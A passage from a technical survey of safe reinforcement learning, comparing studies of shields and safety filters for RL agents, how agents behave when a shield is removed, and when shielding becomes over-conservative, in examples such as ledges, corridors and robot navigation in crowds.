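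Carr and colleagues used six grid tasks in which the agent cannot see its exact situation. In one, the agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing where it started. The agent received a list of the positions it might be in, and the shield blocked any action that could lead to a violation or a dead end from any of them. The learning algorithm, REINFORCE, makes actions more likely after episodes with a high return. Some agents had a shield for the first 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes and then lost it, either suddenly or gradually. In the gradual version, the probability that the shield applied fell from 1 to 0.

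The table shows how many episodes out of 5,000 included a violation, averaged over the six tasks.

| Protection | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |

In Carr and colleagues' experiments, agents that first learned with a shield had a violation in 0.1% of episodes after its gradual removal and failed in 10% after its sudden removal. The abstract says that agents remain safe after initial learning with a shield. This is nearly true of gradual removal, but few designers would call a 10% failure rate safe. Even after sudden removal, though, the agents failed half as often as agents that had never had a shield. In Snake, by contrast, the agents trained with a shield did worse than the one trained without it.

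### What could explain the disagreement

The two studies measured different things. The Snake agents stopped learning before they played without the shield, so their results show what they had learned under protection. The grid agents trained for up to 4,000 more episodes after the removal began, when mistakes could reduce their reward. After sudden removal, they failed in about 47% of those episodes (1,867 of 4,000), so they too had learned little caution from the shield. Neither study isolates this explanation. To do so, Carr and colleagues would have had to freeze their agents at episode 1,000 and test them without the shield.

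Task difficulty probably matters too. The unshielded Snake agent already won 87% of its games, so a shield had little to add. On the grids, unshielded agents often failed to find the goal at all. In one task, they learned to stay in a corner that the patrolling robots never reached, earning an average reward of −100 when 991 was possible. In the maze of traps, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps, while a shielded one reached the goal after about 47. The shield thus let agents succeed early, and they could still use that experience after it was removed. When Carr and colleagues let the agents see everything, REINFORCE quickly found the best policy even without a shield. This supports the explanation, although that comparison did not involve removing a shield.

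The lack of feedback about blocked actions explains part of the Snake result, since the informed shields helped. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty did not help more because it falls on actions that might lead to a collision later, rather than on the move that causes it. They also trained a cautious agent that gained nothing from cutting off its opponent. Its shielded versions were again less safe than the unshielded one once the shield was removed, so the reckless reward is not the main cause.

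In the grid study, how the shield was removed made the largest difference. Both schedules exposed the agent to penalties, but removing the shield suddenly caused about 70 times as many violations during training as fading it out. Part of the difference is that a fading shield still blocks many actions. The agent also meets its first failures among mostly successful episodes, which may help it correct single mistakes without losing the rest of what it has learned.

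### Reliance on a filter in spacecraft docking

The largest experiment on whether agents come to rely on a shield is in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022). Run-time assurance is an engineering term for a monitor that overrides unsafe commands. The researchers trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each combination of task, algorithm and monitor, and tested every agent with the monitor on and off. They found that agents "sometimes" become dependent on it.

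In the main task, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and must come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 metres per second, while obeying a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. A simplex filter switches to a backup controller at the last moment, while an active set-invariance filter (ASIF) makes the smallest correction that keeps the craft safe. Explicit versions of both filters use a safe region defined in advance, and implicit versions predict whether the backup controller could still keep the craft safe.

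The table shows results for PPO agents on a two-dimensional docking task. Only some agents received a penalty when the filter intervened. The arrows go from success with the filter on to success with it off.

| Filter | Success, no penalty | Success, penalty | Violations per run, filter off (no penalty / penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex | 85% → 83% | 88% → 89% | 155 / 1 |
| Implicit simplex | 92% → 34% | 73% → 46% | 148 / 148 |
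| Explicit ASIF | 96% → 23% | 93% → 80% | 127 / 153 |
| Implicit ASIF | 96% → 19% | 95% → 77% | 115 / 156 |

Small differences in this table mean little, because success ranged from 68% to 93% across groups of agents that apparently all trained the same way, with a penalty for violations and no filter. The larger drops show clear reliance on the filter, which the penalty reduced but did not always remove.

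The first row shows why success alone is a poor test. Agents trained with the filter but no penalty docked almost as often after the filter was removed, but they broke the speed limit on 155 steps per run. Agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty also broke it, on about 130 steps. Neither group's reward gave them a reason to respect the limit, so the filter had not caused the speeding.

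The size of the penalty may explain why only the explicit simplex filter produced careful agents here. Each intervention reduced the reward by 0.001, while each step over the maximum speed reduced it by at least 0.1. Docking earned 1, so even 200 interventions took away only a fifth of that amount. With the explicit simplex filter, the agents trained without a penalty scored −22.5 when the filter was on, roughly the total deduction for 242 interventions at 0.1 each. This filter seems to have let them slightly exceed the speed limit before it acted, so the agents trained with penalties would have received the larger deduction. With the implicit simplex filter, the corresponding score was 2.0, which is consistent only with the small deduction. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

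Reliance on the filter also varied with the task and the algorithm. In three-dimensional docking, penalised agents kept success rates of about 90% without the filter in three of the four versions, and in the fourth they learned almost nothing. On the simpler task of balancing a pendulum, most agents did as well without the filter as with it. The exceptions were PPO agents that learned from the filter's corrected action instead of their own. Without the filter, they let the pendulum fall after an average of 65 of 200 steps. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends learning from the corrected action, and SAC learned the pendulum task well that way, but the PPO result shows that the rule does not suit every algorithm.

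Hamilton and colleagues found that agents came to rely on the shield more often with PPO, which learns from the actions of its current policy, than with SAC, which also reuses old data. The choice of algorithm is therefore unlikely to explain why the Snake and grid results disagree. The grid agents used REINFORCE, which resembles PPO in this respect, and the Snake agents used deep Q-learning, which resembles SAC, so the grid agents should have relied on the shield more.

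### Withdrawing a control barrier function gradually

A control barrier function assigns each state a number $h$ that is zero or more where the system is safe and negative where it is not. The controller may choose only actions that satisfy $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$, so the limit on how fast $h$ can fall tightens as $h$ approaches zero, and at zero $h$ cannot fall at all.

Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, used such a function to train a wheeled robot to reach a goal in a small arena with one obstacle. The robot gained 10 points at the goal and lost 10 for colliding, and a collision did not end the episode, so it could keep losing points inside the obstacle. They compared four versions of SAC with ten seeds each:

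- **No protection.** The agents never learned to reach the goal, even when the barrier function protected them in later tests.
- **Filter.** The barrier function overrode the agent near the obstacle throughout training. The agents learned to reach the goal, but without the filter they drove through the obstacle.
- **Reward only.** The agents lost reward for deviating from the barrier function's advice but could still ignore it. They learned neither to reach the goal nor to avoid the obstacle.
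- **Decay.** Near the obstacle, the robot carried out a weighted average of the barrier function's action and its own, and the barrier function's weight fell steadily to zero over training. The agents learned to do both without protection, and could even leave the obstacle after a collision.

The learned values show that in the last two stages of the decay method, agents first found the goal under protection and then learned about the obstacle by hitting it. After 1 million of 5 million steps, their value estimates were almost identical to those of the finished filter-only agents, which were high even inside the obstacle when the robot faced the goal. By the end, the decay agents had learned negative values there.

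This makes the method better suited to training in a simulator than on a real machine. If the barrier function has a weight of 0.25 and outputs a left turn of 0.4 radians per second, while the agent chooses a right turn at the same rate, the robot turns right at 0.2 radians per second, possibly into the obstacle. Guerrier and colleagues trained in simulation, then tested one learned policy of each kind without the barrier function on a real four-wheeled robot. The robot's paths closely matched the simulated ones.

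Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, kept the filter on throughout training but added a reward that favours actions the filter does not have to correct. They removed the filter after training because humanoid robots have little spare computing power and noisy estimates of their own state. Their humanoid then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without it. Gradually withdrawing a filter is therefore not the only way to teach an agent to act safely without it, though successful demonstrations do not show how often rare failures occur.

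### The case for leaving the filter on

An agent's reliance on a safety filter is harmless if the filter is never removed. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) treat the filter as part of the environment, as Alshiekh and colleagues did with their shields. They assume a perfect filter, which prevents every failure and interferes only when necessary. They prove that the best policy in this filtered environment performs as well as the best safe policy, provided the agent keeps acting through the same filter. The proof doesn't require the agent to propose safe actions itself, so it doesn't guarantee safety once the filter is removed.

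Three papers from 2026 also favour training with the filter that the agent will use later:

- In an experiment in *FAITH* (2026), task performance fell when the policy did not train through its filter. Safety fell slightly too, possibly because the policy proposed more unsafe actions, which filled the stored data and made it harder to learn a good filter.
- *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls using the same filter in training and deployment critical, because robots then learn tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides.
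- *Learning When to Act* (2026) studied controllers that try to act as seldom as possible while staying stable. Disabling both the filter and its penalty reduced a measure of the time between actions from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on Cart-Pole, with smaller reductions on a pendulum and a quadrotor. Since both changed together, the comparison does not separate the effect of protection from that of feedback.

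### What to measure before removing a shield

The most direct test of whether an agent relies on its shield is to freeze the policy and run it from the same starting states with the shield on and off. The designer should repeat this for several training seeds, because Hamilton and colleagues found that reliance varied between seeds. The same test should be run on an agent trained without a shield. Without this comparison, the designer can't tell whether shielding made the agent more dangerous or the task was just hard.

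The test has to count violations as well as successes. Interventions while the shield is on are easier to count, but they can overstate or understate how often the agent commits violations without it. In two-dimensional docking, agents trained without a filter triggered the explicit ASIF filter about 135 times per run but committed only about one violation per run when it was off. In three dimensions, penalised agents never triggered the explicit simplex filter in testing but still averaged about one violation per run without it.

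Some runs should start close to danger, as when Guerrier and colleagues started their robot facing the obstacle. A shielded agent may rarely have been in such positions, and runs from ordinary starting positions may not show what it would do in them.

The number of runs needed depends on the risk the designer can accept. To be 95% confident that the failure probability is below 0.1%, a designer needs about 3,000 independent runs without failure. If failures would do real harm, the runs have to take place in a simulator, and the result is then only as reliable as the simulator.

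## Environments in which caution becomes excessive

If a designer leaves a shield on permanently, the agent loses any useful behaviour the shield prevents. How much it loses depends on the environment as well as the shield. Even when the risk estimate is accurate, a rule that barely affects performance in an open field can make a task impossible on a narrow bridge.

### When caution counts as excessive

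A safety method is over-conservative if it prevents behaviour that meets the designer's stated safety limit and the agent does its task worse as a result. The designer can set a penalty for each failure instead of a limit. Without a limit or a penalty, nobody can tell excessive caution from caution the designer wanted.

Suppose a fall from the ledge carries a penalty of 100. After subtracting the expected penalty, the ledge route is worth 15.27 − 3.94 = 11.33. The detour is worth 10, so a method that always chooses it loses 1.33 per trip. The detour becomes the better choice when the penalty exceeds about 134. If the robot must instead keep its failure probability below 5%, the ledge route is allowed and taking the detour loses 5.27 per trip. If the limit is 1%, a robot that must commit to one route has to take the detour.

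One test by Heck and colleagues shows that the same behaviour can be excessive under one failure limit and reasonable under another. In their slippery corridor with a pit, the greedy agent failed 12.5% of the time without a shield, so it already met a limit of 20%. The classical shield still replaced 98% of its choices, while their online and offline shields, which also guarantee the limit, replaced only 6% and 3%. Under a limit of 5%, the offline shield also replaced 98%, so there is no evidence that the classical shield was too strict for this agent at that limit.

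### Measuring the loss

The share of proposed actions that a shield allows is easy to record, and the intervention rate is the share it blocks. Both depend on the agent as much as on the shield. On Heck and colleagues' larger drone task, the classical shield allowed 16% of the greedy agent's choices, 76% of the random agent's and 99% of the timid agent's.

These measures can also fail to show the loss at all. Suppose a shield closes the ledge under a 5% limit, and the robot tries to step onto it at the start of each trip. The shield replaces that step with the first step of the detour and allows the remaining nine steps, so it allows 90% of the robot's actions while reducing the return by 35%. Once the robot learns to propose the detour itself, the intervention rate drops to zero, but the loss stays the same.

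Task completion rates show when caution has stopped an agent altogether, but they miss the excess caution in this example because the robot reaches the charger on every trip. The most direct measure is how much return the agent loses compared with the best policy that meets the same limit, which is 5.27 here. Calculating this requires knowing the best policy, which is usually possible only in a small problem with a known model. For larger problems, a designer can compare several methods at the same measured failure rate. This shows which methods are more cautious than the others need to be, but all of them may still be too cautious.

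### When the reward lies beside the danger

The ledge gives a higher return than the detour because it is shorter, and it is shorter because it runs along the drop. A rule that keeps the robot away from the drop therefore also keeps it from earning the higher return. The size of the loss depends on the length of the detour. If the detour took 20 steps instead of 10, it would return 0, and closing the ledge would reduce the return by 15.27 per trip instead of 5.27, even though the ledge would be no more dangerous.

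The warehouse that Jansen and colleagues simulated has the same problem. All the fork-lift trucks have to deliver their packages to one exit, so the most dangerous area is also where the agent earns its reward. The agent gains 20 points for a delivery and loses 500 for a collision. Ignoring the other rewards, a delivery is worth making if the risk of a collision is below 20/520, or 3.8%. A shield with a limit of 1% would block many deliveries that are worth making.

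The remedy is to restrict the agent according to the failure probability, or to use as small a buffer around the danger as the estimate allows. Oh and colleagues took the second approach with a simulated car, using a filter that compared a learned safety value with a threshold. They tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations. The chosen threshold was 0.4 on one task and 0.1 on another, so a buffer that suits one task may not suit the next. The search also requires trial runs in which the car can crash, and a smaller buffer leaves less room for errors in the safety value.

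### When space is tight

Suppose the robot has to walk along a corridor three cells wide, with lava on both sides, and receives the same penalty in every cell fewer than three steps from the lava. The edge cells are one step from the lava and the centre cells are two steps away, so the penalty applies to the whole corridor and gives the robot no reason to walk along the centre instead of the edge.

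The penalty can still affect whether the robot enters the corridor. If the corridor is 10 steps long and leads to the charger, a safe walk through it has a return of 20 − 10 = 10 before the penalty. A penalty of more than 1 per step makes the return negative, so the robot does better by staying outside if waiting gives zero reward.

The designer could apply the penalty only in cells fewer than two steps from the lava, which would leave the centre free of it. But the warning would then come later, perhaps too late for a vehicle that needs two steps to stop. Lipton and colleagues had this problem on Cart-Pole, where with a short fear radius danger was detected only when the pole could no longer be kept from falling.

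A graded penalty keeps the early warning. If the penalty is 1 per step at the edge and 0.25 in the centre, the walk is worth 7.5 along the centre and 0 along the edge, so the robot enters and stays in the middle. The designer then needs a danger estimate fine enough to distinguish neighbouring cells. The robot also loses 2.5 by walking along the centre, even if doing so carries no risk, so it would again stay out of a long enough corridor.

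Tight spaces also make shields too cautious. Some corridors in Jansen and colleagues' warehouse may be too narrow for two trucks to pass each other. A shield that allows for everything the other trucks might do has to close such a corridor whenever one of them could enter from the far end, however rarely that happens. The trucks could reserve corridors in advance, but this would work only if every truck took part.

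### When no useful action is free of risk

If the detour disappears, the robot can only cross the ledge or stay inland. An absolute shield forbids the crossing, so the robot never falls but also never reaches the charger. A 5% limit would allow the crossing, which has an average return of 15.27.

Staying put may not be safe either. Jansen and colleagues point out that there may be no policy that meets an absolute safety requirement. Suppose falling rocks give the robot a 0.1% chance of being hit on each step that it waits inland, and the charger is in a safe place. Every policy then carries some risk. Waiting for 10 steps carries a 1% chance of being hit, while crossing carries a 3.94% chance of falling, so a shield that minimises risk over the next 10 steps makes the robot wait. If the shield's horizon is 41 steps or more, crossing at once is safer. Jansen and colleagues similarly suggest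 that taking small short-term risks may limit long-term risk.

The obvious remedy is to permit a limited chance of failure. This results in about one fall in every 25 crossings. Probabilistic shields also require transition probabilities, and the restrictions set by the impossibility theorem still apply.

Jansen and colleagues also propose adapting the safety rule to the task, if the designer can express the goal in temporal logic. For example, the rule "never fall" could become "reach the charger without falling, with a probability of at least 95%". Waiting forever would then violate the rule. However, the designer would need to compute a new shield for each destination, whereas a shield for "never fall" works for any task on the same terrain.

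### When other people seem to block every path

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described the "freezing robot problem". In a sufficiently complex crowd, a robot's planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops, even though a usable path often exists. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, adds that the robot may instead make unnecessary evasive movements, which can be dangerous. In one of his trials, a robot hit a wall while moving to avoid people.

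One cause of excessive caution is that predictions about people become less certain the further ahead they reach. Suppose a planner's estimate of a person's sideways speed has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second. The range that contains the person's position with 95% probability is about 1.2 metres wide after one second and 5.9 metres wide after five. In a hall 10 metres wide, the ranges for two people can then cover the full width. A planner that avoids both ranges then has no path through the hall, although the two people will occupy only a small part of them.

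Better predictions shrink these ranges, which is enough to prevent freezing when the crowd is sparse. But Trautman argues that a robot can freeze even with exact predictions of where each person would walk. Suppose four people, each half a metre wide, walk side by side towards the robot in a hall 4 metres wide. If they are evenly spaced, the gaps between them and beside the walls are 40 centimetres wide, and a robot 60 centimetres wide can't get through. If two neighbours each moved 20 centimetres aside, the gap between them would be wide enough. People in crowds routinely make room for one another like this, but a planner that predicts each person separately can't predict it.

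Trautman's remedy was to predict the movements of the people and the robot together. His method, interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a range of smooth paths for each person and the robot, and gives more weight to combinations in which they avoid one another. The robot then follows the path predicted for it. A "multiple goal" version also allows for the possibility that people may be heading for different places.

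He tested the method in 488 runs in a busy Caltech dining hall. At crowd densities of nearly one person per square metre, the multiple-goal version performed about as well as human operators controlling the robot remotely. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner that reacted to nearby obstacles could not cope with densities above 0.55 people per square metre. More caution therefore did not make the robot safer in this setting.

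Joint prediction takes much more computation. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (Trautman, 2017) reports that planners that sample joint paths need on the order of $2^{2nT}$ samples to cover the possible actions of $n$ agents over $T$ steps. For five agents and 10 steps, that is about $10^{30}$. The paper proposes a representation that reduces this to the order of $2^n$.

*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where pedestrians will walk, marks the area where the robot could freeze or get in their way, and steers the robot around it. The paper reports over 80% less freezing than earlier methods in challenging scenarios. The method presumably helps less when the marked area fills the whole passage.

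### Whether people make way

Planners that assume cooperation will mispredict people who don't cooperate. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) tested this with 80 participants in Michigan and Toulouse. In each session, two people built block towers in a 3.5 by 3.5 metre workspace while a robot drove between the tables. The robot predicted their movements with a different method in each of five trials.

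Stratton and colleagues measured how much the robot and the people around it each moved to avoid a collision, with negative scores for movements that made one more likely. In Toulouse, the robot scored 0.183 and people scored 0.024. In Michigan, the robot scored 0.032 and people scored −0.041, so on average people there did not make way for the robot. The Michigan robot was much smaller, which may have made it easier to ignore, but the researchers could not separate the effect of size from other differences between the sites.

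One of the five methods, CoHAN, assumes that people and robots contribute equally to avoiding collisions. In Michigan, its predictions were off by 1.51 metres on average, compared with 1.44 metres for a method that assumes people will stand still. In Toulouse, where people cooperated more, its average error was 0.95 metres.

In the experiment, the robot reached the most goals per second when it ignored people and the fewest when it assumed that they would stand still. But people walked faster when the robot took less direct paths, and in Toulouse, faster and more direct robot movement was associated with greater discomfort. A measure of over-conservatism that counts only the robot's return would leave out these effects on people.

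People concentrating on a task in a small room may behave differently from people crossing a dining hall, so these results do not contradict Trautman's. They suggest that a designer should measure how much people cooperate in the intended setting before relying on that cooperation.

### The claim that filtering need not cost performance

Oh and colleagues argue that safety filtering does not inherently conflict with performance. Their theorem is that an agent acting through a perfect filter, which changes only unsafe actions, can do as well in the long run as the best policy that never fails. An action is safe if it cannot take the agent to a state from which a later failure may be unavoidable.

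The proof compares the best value available with and without the filter. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the action that the filter carries out when the agent proposes $a$. For any estimate $V$ of future value,

$$\sup_{a \in A}\left\{r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma E[V(s')]\right\} = \sup_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\left\{r(s,a) + \gamma E[V(s')]\right\}$$

On the left, the agent may propose any action but the filter always executes a safe one, while on the right the agent may choose only safe actions. Since the agent on the left can get any safe action executed by proposing it, both sides allow exactly the same executed actions and have the same optimal value.

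The theorem requires at least one region where the agent can stay safe forever, training episodes that all start there, and environment rules that do not change over time. The learning algorithm must also find the best policy in the filtered environment. The theorem compares the learned policy only with the best policy that has a failure probability of exactly zero, so it does not show what the agent could earn if the designer accepted a small risk.

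Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In Goal, a car drives to a fixed point while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall. In Circle, it earns reward for driving fast along the edge of a circle inside a square wall. One filter simulates the proposed action followed by a backup policy, and allows the action only if the car could still stop safely. With this filter, the car had no violations in five training runs per task. Its final return matched those of ordinary learners and CPO on Goal and exceeded them on Circle. The filter that used a learned safety value allowed some violations, but fewer than either baseline.

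In these tasks, the car could earn its reward without taking risks. High speeds on Circle made it easy for the car to hit the wall during learning, but the circle lay inside the wall. The pillars and walls did not move, and a stationary car was always safe.

### Testing the claim in harder environments

Where **the reward lies beside the danger**, the claim holds if the agent can approach the danger without any chance of failure. A perfect filter would let a car with reliable brakes drive up to the edge of its safe region. On the ledge, where any step can end in a slip, it blocks the whole route. The robot then earns 10, the most any policy can earn without ever falling, so the theorem is correct, but a designer with a 5% risk limit still loses 5.27 in reward per trip.

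In the lava corridor, a perfect filter is clearly better than a uniform penalty if the robot always moves where it intends. The filter blocks only moves into the lava and leaves all three columns of cells open. The filter becomes too cautious if 5% of moves send the robot one cell sideways instead of in the intended direction, half to each side, and standing still is safe. It lets the robot walk along the centre, because after a slip to the edge the robot can avoid the lava by standing still. But any move from the edge could end in the lava, so the filter keeps the robot there forever. In a corridor 10 steps long, this would happen on 40% of trips. If the robot could step back to the centre after each slip, it would enter the lava on only 1.3% of trips and complete all the others.

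Without the detour, the best policy that never fails is to stay inland, and the filter achieves exactly that result. If rocks also fall inland, only the charger is completely safe, and the theorem does not apply because the robot does not start there.

In a crowd, the filter must account for every movement that people might make. If it allows for a pedestrian stepping in front of the robot at any moment, it may freeze the robot, as the older planners did. If it relies on people making way, it can't guarantee safety among people like the participants in Michigan. The filter also requires the environment to stay the same, but people who learn that a robot always stops for them may give way less often, and the designer would then have to update the filter.

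## How ignorance keeps an agent too cautious

In the corridor and on the ledge, caution can be excessive even if the designer knows every probability. Usually, though, the probabilities are estimates from a limited number of attempts. A method that allows for the error in these estimates treats an action as riskier than it probably is until there is enough data. If the agent therefore avoids the action, it may never collect that data.

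### Assuming the worst model that fits the data

A robust method guards against every model of the environment that is consistent with the data. It calculates an interval for the probability of each outcome, then assumes the most dangerous values within them.

Suppose a designer samples single steps on the ledge, and the robot slips on exactly 1% of them. The table shows the risk of a four-step crossing if the slip rate is at the upper end of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion.

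| Steps sampled | Slips | Highest slip chance in the interval | Assumed risk of a crossing | Ledge under a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.4% | 20.1% | Closed |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.8% | 7.1% | Closed |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.2% | 4.8% | Open |

The true risk is 3.94% in every row. At this slip rate, the ledge opens after about 6,500 sampled steps, including about 65 slips. The overestimate here comes from the width of the interval, whereas pessimistic safety critics overestimate risk because of a term in their training objective. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many samples.

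### Robust shielding

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from such intervals.

1. The program samples every action in every state in a simulator and calculates an interval for each transition probability.
2. For each state, it calculates an upper bound on the failure probability, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible while an opponent picks the worst probabilities in the intervals. If the bound at the start exceeds the designer's limit, the program cannot build a shield.
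3. During a run, the agent has a violation budget, which starts at the limit. With each action, the agent also declares the budget it will have in each possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if the average next budget, under the worst probabilities, is no higher than the current one. No state may receive less than its upper bound from step 2.

In the earlier example, a coin toss sends the robot to one of two ledges, each with an 8% risk, under a 5% limit. Before the toss, the robot can assign a risk budget of 8% to the northern ledge and 2% to the southern one, which averages 5% and lets it cross only the northern ledge. To cross whichever ledge it reaches, it would need 8% for both, which the shield blocks. Heck and colleagues' impossibility theorem does not rule out this scheme, because the agent has to commit to a division of the risk before the toss instead of revealing only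 its current choice.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield permits meets the limit under every model in the intervals. They also prove that, under some further assumptions, the shield lets the agent earn nearly as much reward as any policy that meets this standard. Any excessive caution therefore comes mainly from the intervals.

The 95% confidence in their experiments applies to all the intervals together, so each one must be wider than in the table. With 1,000 uncertain transitions, for example, the assumed risk of a crossing after 10,000 samples would be about 5.7% instead of 4.8%, and the ledge would still be closed.

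An interval also cannot show that an event is impossible. After 10,000 inland steps without a slip, the upper end is still 0.037%, so the agent assumes a 0.37% risk for the ten-step detour, even though the detour is safe. The designer therefore has to supply either a list of the possible transitions or a minimum probability for any transition that can happen.

The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per action in each state. With too few samples, the program sometimes could not build a shield, as in a slippery version of Pacman. With somewhat more, the agents were much safer than required but earned less reward. With the most samples, they earned almost as much reward as agents whose shield used the true probabilities.

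A shield that used estimates without intervals often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit at small and moderate sample sizes. For example, a robot on the ledge has a 37% chance of taking 100 steps without a slip, and it would then estimate the risk as zero.

The safety measurements are rough, because Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used three training runs per setting and 15 episodes per evaluation. An agent that broke the rule in 10% of episodes would get through 15 episodes without a violation about a fifth of the time.

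### The hot stove effect

A simulator can supply samples of any action, but an agent that learns from its own experience stops receiving data about any action it avoids. Denrell and March (2001) showed in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against alternatives that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and unfamiliar ones. They called this the hot stove effect, after a cat that, once burned on a hot stove, would never jump even on a cold one (Fujikawa, *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*).

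Suppose many robots use the ledge. Each estimates the risk as its number of falls divided by its number of crossings, and stops using the ledge for good when the estimate exceeds 5%. A single fall within the first 19 crossings is enough to stop a robot, because 1/19 is 5.3%. The probability of at least one such fall is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0394)^{19} = 53\%.$$

At least 53% of the robots therefore permanently abandon a route that meets the limit. Others stop later, for example after a second fall by the 39th crossing or a third by the 59th, which brings the total to 78%. These figures were calculated for the ledge example and do not come from Denrell and March. Each robot that stops gets a return 5.27 lower on every later trip.

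A robot that falls on its fifth crossing stops with an estimate of 20%, so it never gets the evidence that would lower that estimate. A robot whose first 19 crossings are safe has an estimate of zero, which is also wrong, but it keeps crossing and its estimate moves towards 3.94%. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* describes the general pattern, in which learners correct their overestimates of an alternative's value but not their underestimates. If the true risk were 6%, every robot would eventually stop, so the rule reliably rejects bad ledges, but it often rejects good ones too.

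The bias remains even if the agent uses an alternative less often instead of abandoning it. Suppose each robot crosses the ledge 10 times, then 90 more times if it hasn't fallen and 10 more if it has. Their final estimates of the fall rate average 5.0%, above the true 3.94%, because robots that fall early collect less evidence to offset those falls. Denrell proves that the bias persists in such cases, and that most learners who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule also underestimate the alternative.

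Selective attention can have a similar effect. In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, Rich and Gureckis studied people who attend to only some features when sorting things into categories. A robot that classified all ledges as dangerous might stop checking whether a ledge was wet, and so never learn that the dry ones were safe enough.

According to Denrell and March, the bias weakens when learning is slower, less precise or based on less reliable memory, but the learner is then more likely to persist with a bad alternative. For example, if each robot had to make 100 crossings before it was allowed to stop, the share that eventually stopped would fall from 78% to just over half. But on an icy ledge with a 20% chance of a slip per step, each robot would fall about 59 times before it was allowed to stop.

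Their point about memory also applies to intrinsic fear, whose fear model never stops training on old failures. If someone repaired the ledge, the model would still learn from the past falls, and an agent that stayed away would collect no new examples of safe crossings.

### Exploring beyond the shield

A shield that learns from the agent's own experience can create the same trap. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) studied a shield that improves while the agent trains. The designer knows which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. Every 1,000 episodes, the program recalculates intervals for these probabilities from the recorded steps and computes a new shield.

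By default, the shield permits an action if the agent can then keep the risk of failure over the next 100 steps to at most 5%. If no action qualifies, it permits those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's. When an action's risk is given as an interval, a robust shield uses the highest value and an optimistic shield uses the lowest. For example, if the interval runs from 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic shield allows it.

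Brorholt and colleagues found that updating the shield was not enough, because the shield could not distinguish actions known to be dangerous from actions the agent had hardly tried. They therefore gave the agent a 5% chance at each step of ignoring the shield and picking at random from all actions, including blocked ones. When they restricted this random exploration to permitted actions, the agent tended to stop exploring once the shield had found one acceptable route, and in two of the five test environments it missed better routes.

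Suppose a robot chooses between the two routes and a shield blocks the ledge. With 5% exploration, it steps onto the ledge on one trip in 40. With Clopper-Pearson intervals, the assumed risk of that first step drops below 5% after 72 tries without a slip, or about 2,900 trips. If the robot slips once, it needs about 110 tries. The robot also keeps exploring where the evidence of danger is already strong. On the icy ledge, one trip in 200 would end in a fall for as long as it kept exploring. Brorholt and colleagues suggest directing exploration towards actions with little data, which would reduce this wasted exploration, but they did not test it.

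Each experiment was repeated 100 times. In Gravity, the agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well and fails if it crashes into the well. Without a shield, the final policy earned 30.35 but failed in 99.2% of episodes. With a shield that used the true probabilities, the agent earned 19.86 and failed in 4.5% of episodes. With the robust adaptive shield, it earned 8.27 and failed in about 4%. Since the two shields had similar failure rates, most of the difference in reward between them probably comes from not knowing the probabilities.

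Not knowing the probabilities can also make an agent less safe. In a task where an aircraft had to avoid another plane, the agent's final policy under the robust shield failed in about 8% of episodes. The agent had found a mediocre route early, and the shield kept it there because the intervals for other routes were wider. Brorholt and colleagues point out that one of those routes might have been safer. The optimistic shields let the agent explore more of them.

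The timing of updates mattered too. The table shows the final reward and failure rate for three environments. In Antlion, an ant has to walk around a predator, and in Sinkholes the agent looks for goals among holes.

| Episodes between updates | Antlion | Sinkholes | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −10.74 / 9.7% | 78.71 / 5.4% | −2.32 / 0.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.27 / 4.5% | 57.05 / 3.6% | 8.27 / 3.9% |
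| 2,000 | 6.06 / 4.0% | 57.93 / 3.6% | 12.92 / 8.2% |

Frequent updates greatly reduced the reward in Antlion and Gravity, possibly because a shield computed from the first 250 episodes blocks good routes before the agent has learned much about them. But frequent updates gave a higher reward in Sinkholes, so a designer would have to test several update intervals.

### Growing a safe set and certifying it

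The two previous methods estimate every action in every state separately, so thousands of steps on one ledge provide no information about the next ledge. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by assuming a linear MDP, where the designer describes each state and action by a list of known features, and the probability of reaching any set of next states is a weighted sum of those features. Only the weights are unknown, so data from one place also improve the estimates for similar places.

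The method looks for a set of states in which the agent can stay for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. For a state $x$ and action $u$, the program uses a cautious estimate of the probability of staying in the set:

$$\hat\theta^\top \phi(x,u) - \beta\,\sigma(x,u)$$

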